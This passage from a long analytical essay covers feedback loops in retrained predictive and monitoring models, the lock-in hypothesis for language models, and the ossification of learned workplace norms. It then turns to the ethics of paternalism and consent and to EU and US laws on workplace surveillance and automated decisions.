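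The researchers set the models to wrongly flag 20% of survivors at the start. When doctors trusted the models completely, this rate kept rising as the researchers retrained them. A model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated ended up ranking patients better than one retrained under these conditions, although retraining was clearly better without the feedback loop. Retraining only on the past year's data was among the worst options because it discarded the older, uncorrupted records. Doctors who sometimes relied on their own judgment slowed the damage considerably.

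The area under the curve, a common accuracy measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, failed to show much of the problem. With one type of model, it stayed stable while false alarms multiplied. The researchers call their study a worst-case analysis, and real doctors would rarely turn every false alarm into a death.

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) used data on 130,000 patients from two hospital systems to study the opposite effect, in which acting on correct warnings makes them look wrong in later data. If a model correctly warned that a patient would die and doctors prevented the death, the record showed a patient with dangerous signs who survived. A model retrained on such records learns that the signs are less dangerous than they are.

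In the main simulation, the researchers divided the records into ten periods and retrained the model after each one, always setting its threshold to catch 90% of deaths. Even when only 5% of the correct warnings prevented a death, the share of survivors whom the model correctly left unflagged (its specificity) fell from 44% to 27% after one retraining. This raised the number of false alarms per 1,000 survivors from 560 to 730. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell less, from 60% to 48%. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that, in the published version, specificity fell by a relative 9% to 39% after one retraining.

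Using one model can also distort the data for another. When doctors had been using a model that predicted kidney injury, a new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, because preventing kidney injuries had also prevented some deaths. When the two models ran together and doctors acted on three-quarters of their correct warnings, each model's effective accuracy fell by 25% to 28%. Acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition, so the other's prediction was out of date.

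Both effects could occur in systems that monitor conduct. If a doctor gives in to a false alert about an unusual drug, the record gains another example of the usual drug, so the mistake reinforces the norm, much as in the simulation by Adam and colleagues. The Korean anticoagulant checker, which estimates the chance that a pharmacist would intervene, might have the opposite problem. If doctors correct their orders after an alert, pharmacists will have less reason to intervene, and a retrained model may learn that such orders are safe. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), the effects of a feedback loop may appear only after a model has been in use for some time, so a short trial could miss them.

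### Lock-in between people and language models

Language models learn from people and then influence what people believe. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop can entrench false beliefs. In their mathematical model, everyone makes noisy measurements of an unknown quantity. An AI combines their beliefs and reports the result. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI, so they count their own opinions twice. The AI then learns these exaggerated opinions.

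Let N be the number of people plus the AI, λ₁ the AI's trust in each person, and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The group is certain to miss the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and one AI, both trust levels need only exceed 0.1. That threshold seems low, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to discount each opinion more as a group grows. Nurses could make the same mistake with a monitor if they took its alerts as independent evidence of good practice, even though it had learned the practice from them.

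The researchers then had a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. Another copy played an expert that read everyone's opinions and summarised them. On each of four topics, the group converged on a fairly extreme view. This illustrates the mechanism, but the same model played every part, and real people may defer to an expert less readily.

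Qiu and colleagues also analysed real conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models over about a year. If the loop were narrowing people's ideas, the variety of users' messages should have fallen, especially after OpenAI released versions trained on newer data. On moral, political and religious subjects, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards after all three version changes studied. But when the researchers followed the most active users individually and controlled for other factors, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant fall. They call the evidence preliminary, and something else that changed at the same times may explain the falls.

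### The argument for ossification

A better practice is usually rare at first, so a monitor trained on past conduct will flag it. If the flags lead some people to stop using it, it takes longer to show that the practice works, and retraining on the newer data makes the old practice look even more normal. Warning judges about unusual sentences could have this effect on sentencing, and filters trained on doctors' past overrides could have a similar effect on which alerts doctors see.

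Norms also change through argument and law. If a clinical trial shows that a higher dose is better, a medical society can change its guidelines and doctors will change their practice together. The dosing example suggests that a learned norm can follow such a change within a few retrainings, and staff can rewrite a language model's instructions in an afternoon. This works well for practices that already have evidence behind them, but someone usually has to try a practice before there is a reason to run a trial, and the monitor discourages people from trying it.

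People can also override alerts, as doctors do with more than 90% of many types of hospital alert. That override rate would leave the spread in the dosing example almost unchanged, but monitors that people mostly ignore also prevent few errors. Ossification is a greater danger where overriding is harder, as for a Chinese judge who has to justify an unusual sentence to the court's leaders.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, offers a mathematical reason for optimism about retraining. He assumes that outcomes depend partly on the model and partly on a signal that the model doesn't affect, such as the quality of a video on a site that predicts how long people will watch. Each retraining then gives

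next model = (α × signal + β × current model) / (1 + δ)

where α is the strength of the signal, β is the strength of the feedback, and δ is a penalty on large predictions that the developer chooses. With β = 1.5 and no penalty, the predictions grow without limit. With δ = 1, each retraining removes a quarter of the remaining distance to a stable model that is proportional to the signal. So even when feedback is stronger than the signal, retraining can recover the right pattern, though not necessarily the right scale.

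This result concerns the average outcome in each situation, whereas ossification is mainly a loss of variety. In the original dosing example, the average stayed the same while the spread shrank. A monitor could therefore learn the average dose perfectly and still drive out unusual doses that might have proved better. The signal Hardt hopes to recover may also be a bad habit that people had before the monitor was introduced.

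Feedback loops can occur without a monitor. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* points out that studies of diagnosed patients shape how doctors diagnose later patients. If doctors tend to miss a disease in some group, the studies will include few patients from that group, and doctors may go on missing the disease. Software could spread such errors faster, since one model can serve many hospitals, but removing the software wouldn't eliminate them.

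Narrowing is also often what an employer wants. If almost every departure is a mistake, as when staff skip hand-washing, less variety is an improvement. But a mistake usually harms one patient, while a discovery can help everyone treated afterwards. If a monitor prevents 1,000 departures, of which 100 would each have harmed a patient and one would have led to a treatment that spared 500 later patients from harm, it does more harm than good. But if there were only a one-in-ten chance that anyone would have noticed the better treatment and spread it, the monitor would leave an expected 50 patients harmed, fewer than the 100 it protected, and would be worth having.

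The argument for ossification is therefore strongest where people measure results and share what they learn. In those settings, an employer could protect experiments by switching off alerts for anyone who registers a trial of a new method. This would work better for researchers than for the Chinese factory workers, who hid their faster methods because they expected blame if something went wrong.

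### Remedies

The most reliable remedy is to leave some people unmonitored and train the next version on their conduct. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) proposes this for medical risk scores and notes that, if developers choose the group at random, it also works like a clinical trial of the score. Such a trial can measure the effect of deploying the score. The original theory of performative prediction can't define that effect because, as *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out, it leaves out the case with no model in use.

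People in the comparison group lose whatever benefit the system provides. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women in the comparison group would get ordinary care without the score, and some who needed aspirin might not receive it. The researchers argue that updating the score without such a group would make it less accurate for everyone. Under their assumptions, the total loss from a group of the best size grows in proportion to N^(2/3) for a population of N, so a population eight times as large has half the loss per person.

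In the dosing example, a system trained only on unmonitored doctors would keep its spread at 1.00. If 10% of doctors were unmonitored but the developer trained on everyone's doses together, the spread would settle at 0.80, the same as when doctors override 10% of alerts. Real comparison groups are harder to keep separate because unmonitored doctors may copy monitored colleagues or keep habits from earlier alerts, so it is probably better to exempt whole clinics than individuals. A hospital could also keep written rules about known dangers, such as allergies, on for everybody.

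In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to track the people whom predictions affect. Developers can then treat those cases differently in training, but in simulations by Vaid and colleagues, this didn't fully solve the problem of predictions altering later training data. When they added an input marking patients whose predictions had already been acted on, the model relied too heavily on it. Removing those patients left fewer examples of the outcome to learn from.

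Adam and colleagues got their best results by dropping every new case that the model had flagged. This would be a serious mistake for a monitor of conduct, because removing all the flagged doses from the records narrows the spread just as much as persuading every doctor to change those doses.

A better log would record what the doctor originally chose as well as what the patient received. If doctors' preferences haven't changed, a system trained on their original choices will not learn a narrower range of choices. However, people also learn to avoid triggering alerts, as Kenyan clinicians may have done when their share of red alerts fell, and a log of alerts would miss this change.

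Developers can also keep training on old data. In the dosing example, training on all past rounds equally gives spreads of 0.88, 0.85 and 0.84 over three rounds, instead of 0.88, 0.82 and 0.79. This slows the narrowing but doesn't stop it, because data from before the monitor make up a smaller share each round. Giving those original data a permanent weight of 20% would keep the spread from falling below about 0.80. But it would also preserve any mistakes doctors made at the time, and the old records would not reflect newer drugs or laws.

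A norm could instead expire, ending its alerts unless somebody renews it. Vaid and colleagues suggest something similar for individual predictions, such as a forecast of death that holds for 12 hours instead of three days. People would then have to review the norm, and a hospital could use the pause to see what staff do without alerts. If it staggered the pauses across wards, the wards without alerts would also be a comparison group.

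The right length for the pause would depend on how quickly old habits return. Hand-washing in monitored hospital units dropped after individual tracking ended, but truck drivers kept their safer habits for at least two months. If doctors had fully adopted a narrower range of doses, data from a short pause would mostly reflect habits they had learned under monitoring.

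## Arguments and laws on paternalism, consent and appeal

A driver who hates distraction warnings and an office worker who objects to webcam monitoring may both call the systems paternalistic. The word fits the driver's case better, because the warnings are largely for the driver's own good. Most monitoring at work protects other people or serves the employer, so it needs a different justification.

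### Which alerts are paternalistic

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin sets out three conditions for paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. A person acts paternalistically when they interfere with someone else's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because they believe it will do that person good. Alerts meet these conditions to very different degrees.

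| Alert | Whom it mainly protects | Who can refuse it | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction warning in a private car | The driver and other road users | The driver, who can switch it off until the next start | A few seconds of noise |
| Prescribing alert | The patient | The doctor, who can override it | A changed or delayed order |
| Report to an employer | The employer, customers or colleagues | Usually nobody except the employer | Coaching, discipline or dismissal |

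A beep from a distraction-warning system barely limits a driver's liberty, since the driver can keep reading a phone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts warnings and reminders as nudges, which predictably change what people do without forbidding anything or significantly changing their economic incentives. The European Union interferes more by requiring the system in every new car and having it switch back on at each start. Even this requirement isn't purely paternalistic, because a distracted driver may also kill a pedestrian.

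Philosophers also distinguish soft from hard paternalism. In an example from John Stuart Mill, someone is about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows.

A driver who hasn't noticed how long he has been looking down is like the person who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe, so a soft paternalist can accept the warning. If he hears it and deliberately keeps looking down, soft paternalism no longer justifies interfering for his sake. Justifying Tesla's lockout from Autopilot would then require either hard paternalism or an appeal to the danger to others, which is much easier to defend.

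Sunstein's list of nudges also includes telling people what others like them do, which describes Medicare's first letters to doctors fairly well. The later letters mentioned a review, which added a threat. Both sets were meant to protect patients and Medicare's budget, so neither was paternalistic towards the doctors.

A prescribing alert can be paternalistic towards the patient, though not towards the doctor. Suppose a patient understands the risk of a stroke and still refuses a blood thinner because she is more afraid of bleeding. Software that has learned that such patients nearly always get the drug will flag the omission. If the alert leads the doctor to press her again, the hospital is interfering with her choice for her own good. Dworkin's entry describes a similar case, in which the state stops companies from making cigarettes to protect smokers who accept the risk, and calls it impure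 paternalism.

Reports to an employer usually fail Dworkin's third condition. A fleet camera might beep in the cab and also send the video to a manager. To claim that it sends the video only to keep the driver safe, the company would have to show that the report makes the driver safer than the beep alone. It may, since coaching probably explains part of the improvement in some fleets. But a company that also uses the video in performance reviews is controlling the driver for its own purposes.

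### Control for other people's benefit

Dworkin's earlier essay *Paternalism* started from Mill's principle that we may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. By that standard, a hospital may check prescriptions even if its doctors object, if the alerts prevent enough harm to justify the interruptions. An employer that looks for data theft can make a similar argument, though usually less is at stake.

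Timing how fast a warehouse worker scans parcels is harder to defend this way. Slow scanning harms nobody in Mill's sense, and the company mainly wants more work for the same wages. The company would have to rely on the workers' agreement, which may not be freely given. The New Jersey worker who objected to webcam photographs says her employer fired her for it, and European data-protection authorities doubt that employees can freely consent to their employer using their data.

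*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes Human Rights Watch research in about a dozen countries. Drivers told the researchers that they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. Monitoring can therefore make people less safe. The drivers' acceptance also reflects how much they needed the work and does not show that they approved of the system.

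Other workers can't agree to monitoring because they don't know about it. *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) summarises a report by research and labour organisations on monitoring in California, which found that employers often collect data without employees' knowledge. Telling employees about the monitoring still wouldn't give them a choice about it.

Some philosophers ask what people would agree to if they were well informed and suitably motivated. Most doctors would probably accept an alert about a tenfold overdose. They would be less likely to let the hospital count how often they override alerts in a pay review, partly because many overrides are correct. Consent to receive alerts therefore shouldn't count as consent to have overrides reported to the hospital, even if the same software does both.

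### The case for monitoring

Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, gives a simple argument for interfering: if we can stop people from harming themselves, we have no reason not to. He also gives two replies, that a policy of interfering may do more harm than good in the long run, and that people may have a right to run their own lives even when interference would help them.

Both replies are weaker when the mistake is a slip. Nobody on the Pittsburgh ward decided to stop the heart patient's thyroid drug, so an alert would not have overruled anyone. A learned norm can also catch slips that nobody wrote a rule for, as about two-thirds of MedAware's alerts in Boston did.

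Consistency is the main argument for China's sentencing warnings, and it is also a strong argument for using similar systems in the workplace. Employers already judged their staff without software, and a supervisor's favouritism leaves no record to check.

Many people also say they want the feedback, as most of the Subaru owners did. But those drivers got the warnings themselves and could switch them off, so their answers are little evidence that they would want the same camera to report to their boss.

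Defenders of nudges add that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and an ordering screen has to list one drug first. This is a good reply to anyone who wants neutral software, but it doesn't justify alerts, because a hospital can easily have an ordering screen that sends no alert about unusual orders.

### The case against

People may stop using their own judgment when software advises them. Kenyan officers often left the AI checker's harmful advice in their notes, and Chinese prosecutors found it hard to depart from the sentence the software suggested. These findings show that people defer to software, but not that their skills decline, which would take years to measure.

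Monitoring also reduces privacy, and learning norms from people can reduce it further. An employer can enforce a rule against copying customer files by watching only those files, but software that learns what is normal needs weeks of records on everybody, including employees it will never flag.

The objection I would expect to matter most to minorities is that a learned norm treats the majority's habits as the standard.

 

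Suppose 950 warehouse workers take one long break a day and 50 take several short ones to pray. The short breaks have a probability of 5% and score 0.95, so a threshold of 0.90 flags all 50 people every day and none of the other 950. If the software could identify religious workers, it could learn that short breaks are normal for them, but few people would want an employer's software to infer who is religious. The employer would do better to let workers register the arrangement, or to stop scoring breaks.

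Simet and Bacciarelli report that in 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo, whose system gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. The system treated all absences alike, as an outlier score would.

Even when nobody wrote a norm, people chose the data, the comparison group and the threshold, and decided what an alert would lead to. Critics also argue that nobody is accountable for such a norm, which is therefore only partly true. But responsibility is hard to assign in practice, because a manager can blame the vendor, the vendor can blame the data, and the colleagues whose conduct supplied the data never meant to set a standard for anyone.

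### Whether a learned norm is harder to contest

Someone accused of breaking a written rule can deny the facts, argue that the rule doesn't cover the case, or challenge the rule itself. Someone flagged for deviating from a learned norm can deny the facts in the same way. Ana, the employee who opened 90 files in a day, could show that a colleague had been using her account.

Arguing that the norm doesn't cover her case is harder for Ana, because she would have to know which facts the software used and whether it compared her with her team or with her own past behavior. A learned norm is harder to challenge than a written rule because it has no text or stated purpose, but easier because it lacks the authority a written rule gets from the employer's right to make it. It shows only that most people act differently, so an employer who wants to punish Ana still has to explain what was wrong with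 opening the files.

A sensible policy would treat a deviation from a learned norm as a reason to investigate, and allow punishment only for breaking a written rule. This would work less well in medicine, where good practice often goes beyond the written rules, but a panel of colleagues could judge those cases.

Written standards can also be hard to contest if the company keeps them secret. A language model's fluent explanation of its verdict may not reflect how it reached that verdict. Asking the same model again would be a weak appeal, especially since models can judge more harshly when they consider one rule at a time.

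Appeals matter because automated decisions are often wrong. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared, or roughly one in seven of all workers surveyed. The true share of workers wrongly deactivated could be higher, because some people don't appeal and some appeals fail unfairly, or lower, because deactivated workers may have been more likely to answer the survey.

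### What an explanation and an appeal should contain

Ana's employer should tell her that she opened 90 files on Tuesday, that the software compared this with her average of 40, and that anything above 70 triggers an alert. It should also tell her how often such alerts are right. In the earlier example, only about one alert in 1,350 pointed to a real theft, so an alert alone is little reason to suspect her of theft. She could then reply that she was covering for a sick colleague, which the log didn't record.

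Publishing the threshold would help a thief stay just below it. The employer could avoid most of this problem by giving the details only to people affected by an alert. Some thieves would still learn something, but it is reasonable to accept this so that people can answer an accusation.

An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision, has the power to reverse it, and will consider reasons that aren't in the data. Otherwise the reviewer may just confirm that the recorded number is over the limit. The appeal also has to be quick, because a driver who gets her account back after a month has still lost that month's income.

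When an appeal succeeds, the developer should correct the system as well as the decision, or Ana will get another alert the next time she covers for someone. Confident employees will appeal more often than frightened ones, so the employer should also check for errors in a random sample of alerts that nobody contested.

### European law

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* lists recruitment, promotion, dismissal and task allocation among the other high-risk uses at work. High-risk systems are legal but subject to duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a monitor may fall under the Act because part of it is learned.

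These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July delayed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for systems used in employment is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers AI that infers emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and exempts systems used for medical or safety reasons. Fatigue doesn't count as an emotion under the preamble, so the ban doesn't stop a haulage company from using a camera to detect drowsy drivers. A call centre can't use software to flag agents who sound angry, but it could still look for anger in their written messages, because text alone isn't biometric data.

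A separate EU regulation limits how the compulsory distraction and drowsiness warning systems in new cars can use data. The systems must process the data in a closed loop, keep no more than they need, delete it immediately after processing and give no third party access. This keeps the warning private to the driver. The limits don't cover a camera that a fleet owner adds, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does.

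The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. In August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for breaking this rule and for not telling drivers enough about such decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed.

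Customers gave the ratings in that system, but Uber decided the consequences of a low rating. A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each suspension with a click. That may not be enough, since the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about credit scores that a score can itself be an automated decision if others rely on it heavily.

### The Amazon fine

Amazon's warehouse workers in France use scanners that record their activity. Vie publique's *Surveillance des salariés* (2024) reports that France's data-protection regulator, the CNIL, acted after complaints from employees and announced a €32 million fine in January 2024, after four years of proceedings. According to Brussels Signal's *French regulator hammers Amazon with €32 million fine over ‘intrusive staff surveillance’* (2024), the CNIL objected to Amazon's measures of how long a scanner had been inactive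 and how fast an employee scanned items, and to the amount of data Amazon kept.

Amazon appealed. On 23 December 2025, France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million and held that some of the real-time tracking was lawful, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*. So French law doesn't ban all real-time productivity tracking, though Amazon must still pay a fine for part of what it did.

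The company chose these measures itself, so the case wasn't about a learned norm. But the argument over how much data an employer may keep matters more for learned norms than for written ones. A supervisor can respond to a stopped scanner and then delete the record, while software has to keep weeks of such records to learn an employee's usual pace.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU gives its strongest rights of appeal to people who work through apps, under the Platform Work Directive. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge them, and only a human can decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Workers are entitled to written reasons for a suspension and can ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing these systems, which gives workers some say over a norm before the systems flag anyone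 for deviating from it.

EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only four met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, listed them as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that hadn't published a draft. Until a country writes the directive into law, its platform workers generally can't enforce it against a private company, though they can still use the GDPR.

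### State laws in the United States

The American state laws on monitoring already in force mostly require employers to notify employees. Maine's took effect on 29 July 2026, and Manatt's *State Law Updates in California, Maine and New York* notes that Connecticut, Delaware and New York already had similar requirements. Maine also lets employees refuse to install monitoring apps on their own phones, and it restricts audio and video monitoring in their homes and cars. Its law exempts safety cameras and GPS tracking of company vehicles, according to Bernstein Shur's *Maine Enacts Law to Protect Workers from Employer Surveillance*, so it may give little protection to a truck driver with a camera in the cab.

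Colorado has replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a narrower one that centres on notice, records and human review. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* advises employers to check the tools they use to manage performance.

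California's governor signed several laws on AI at work in September 2026. One keeps licensed health workers, rather than AI, in charge of clinical decisions, according to *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026). Another, AB 1883, bans employers from using AI surveillance to infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. It specifies no start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for new Californian laws.

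The text of the law in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) also allows surveillance tools "to ensure safety", but leaves some doubt about whether a safety tool may infer emotions. It is also unclear whether attention counts as an emotional state. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described webcam systems that use facial expressions and body movements to judge whether employees are paying attention. An employer could argue that these systems measure concentration rather than feelings.

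SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, is the Californian law closest to a right of appeal. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) gives the full text. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result and the employee must get written notice. The law covers software based on machine learning or statistics, which includes a learned baseline. Employers also may not use such software to infer protected characteristics such as religion, which rules out one way of fixing the false alerts about prayer breaks.

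SB 947 would help Ana less than it seems to. She could ask for a description of her own data and learn that she had opened 90 files. The law doesn't entitle her to the average, the threshold or the comparison group, so she wouldn't know what norm she had departed from. The reviewer may also corroborate the result with the same data that produced it, and so could confirm that she opened 90 files without asking why. The law doesn't require a second person to hear an appeal.

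The law also gives her no right to sue and leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. If one of them brings a case and shows that the employer used an automated system to discipline her, the employer has to prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. But the law covers only discipline and dismissal, so if she loses a good shift or a promotion because of an alert, or the alert just stays in her file, she may never find out about the alert.
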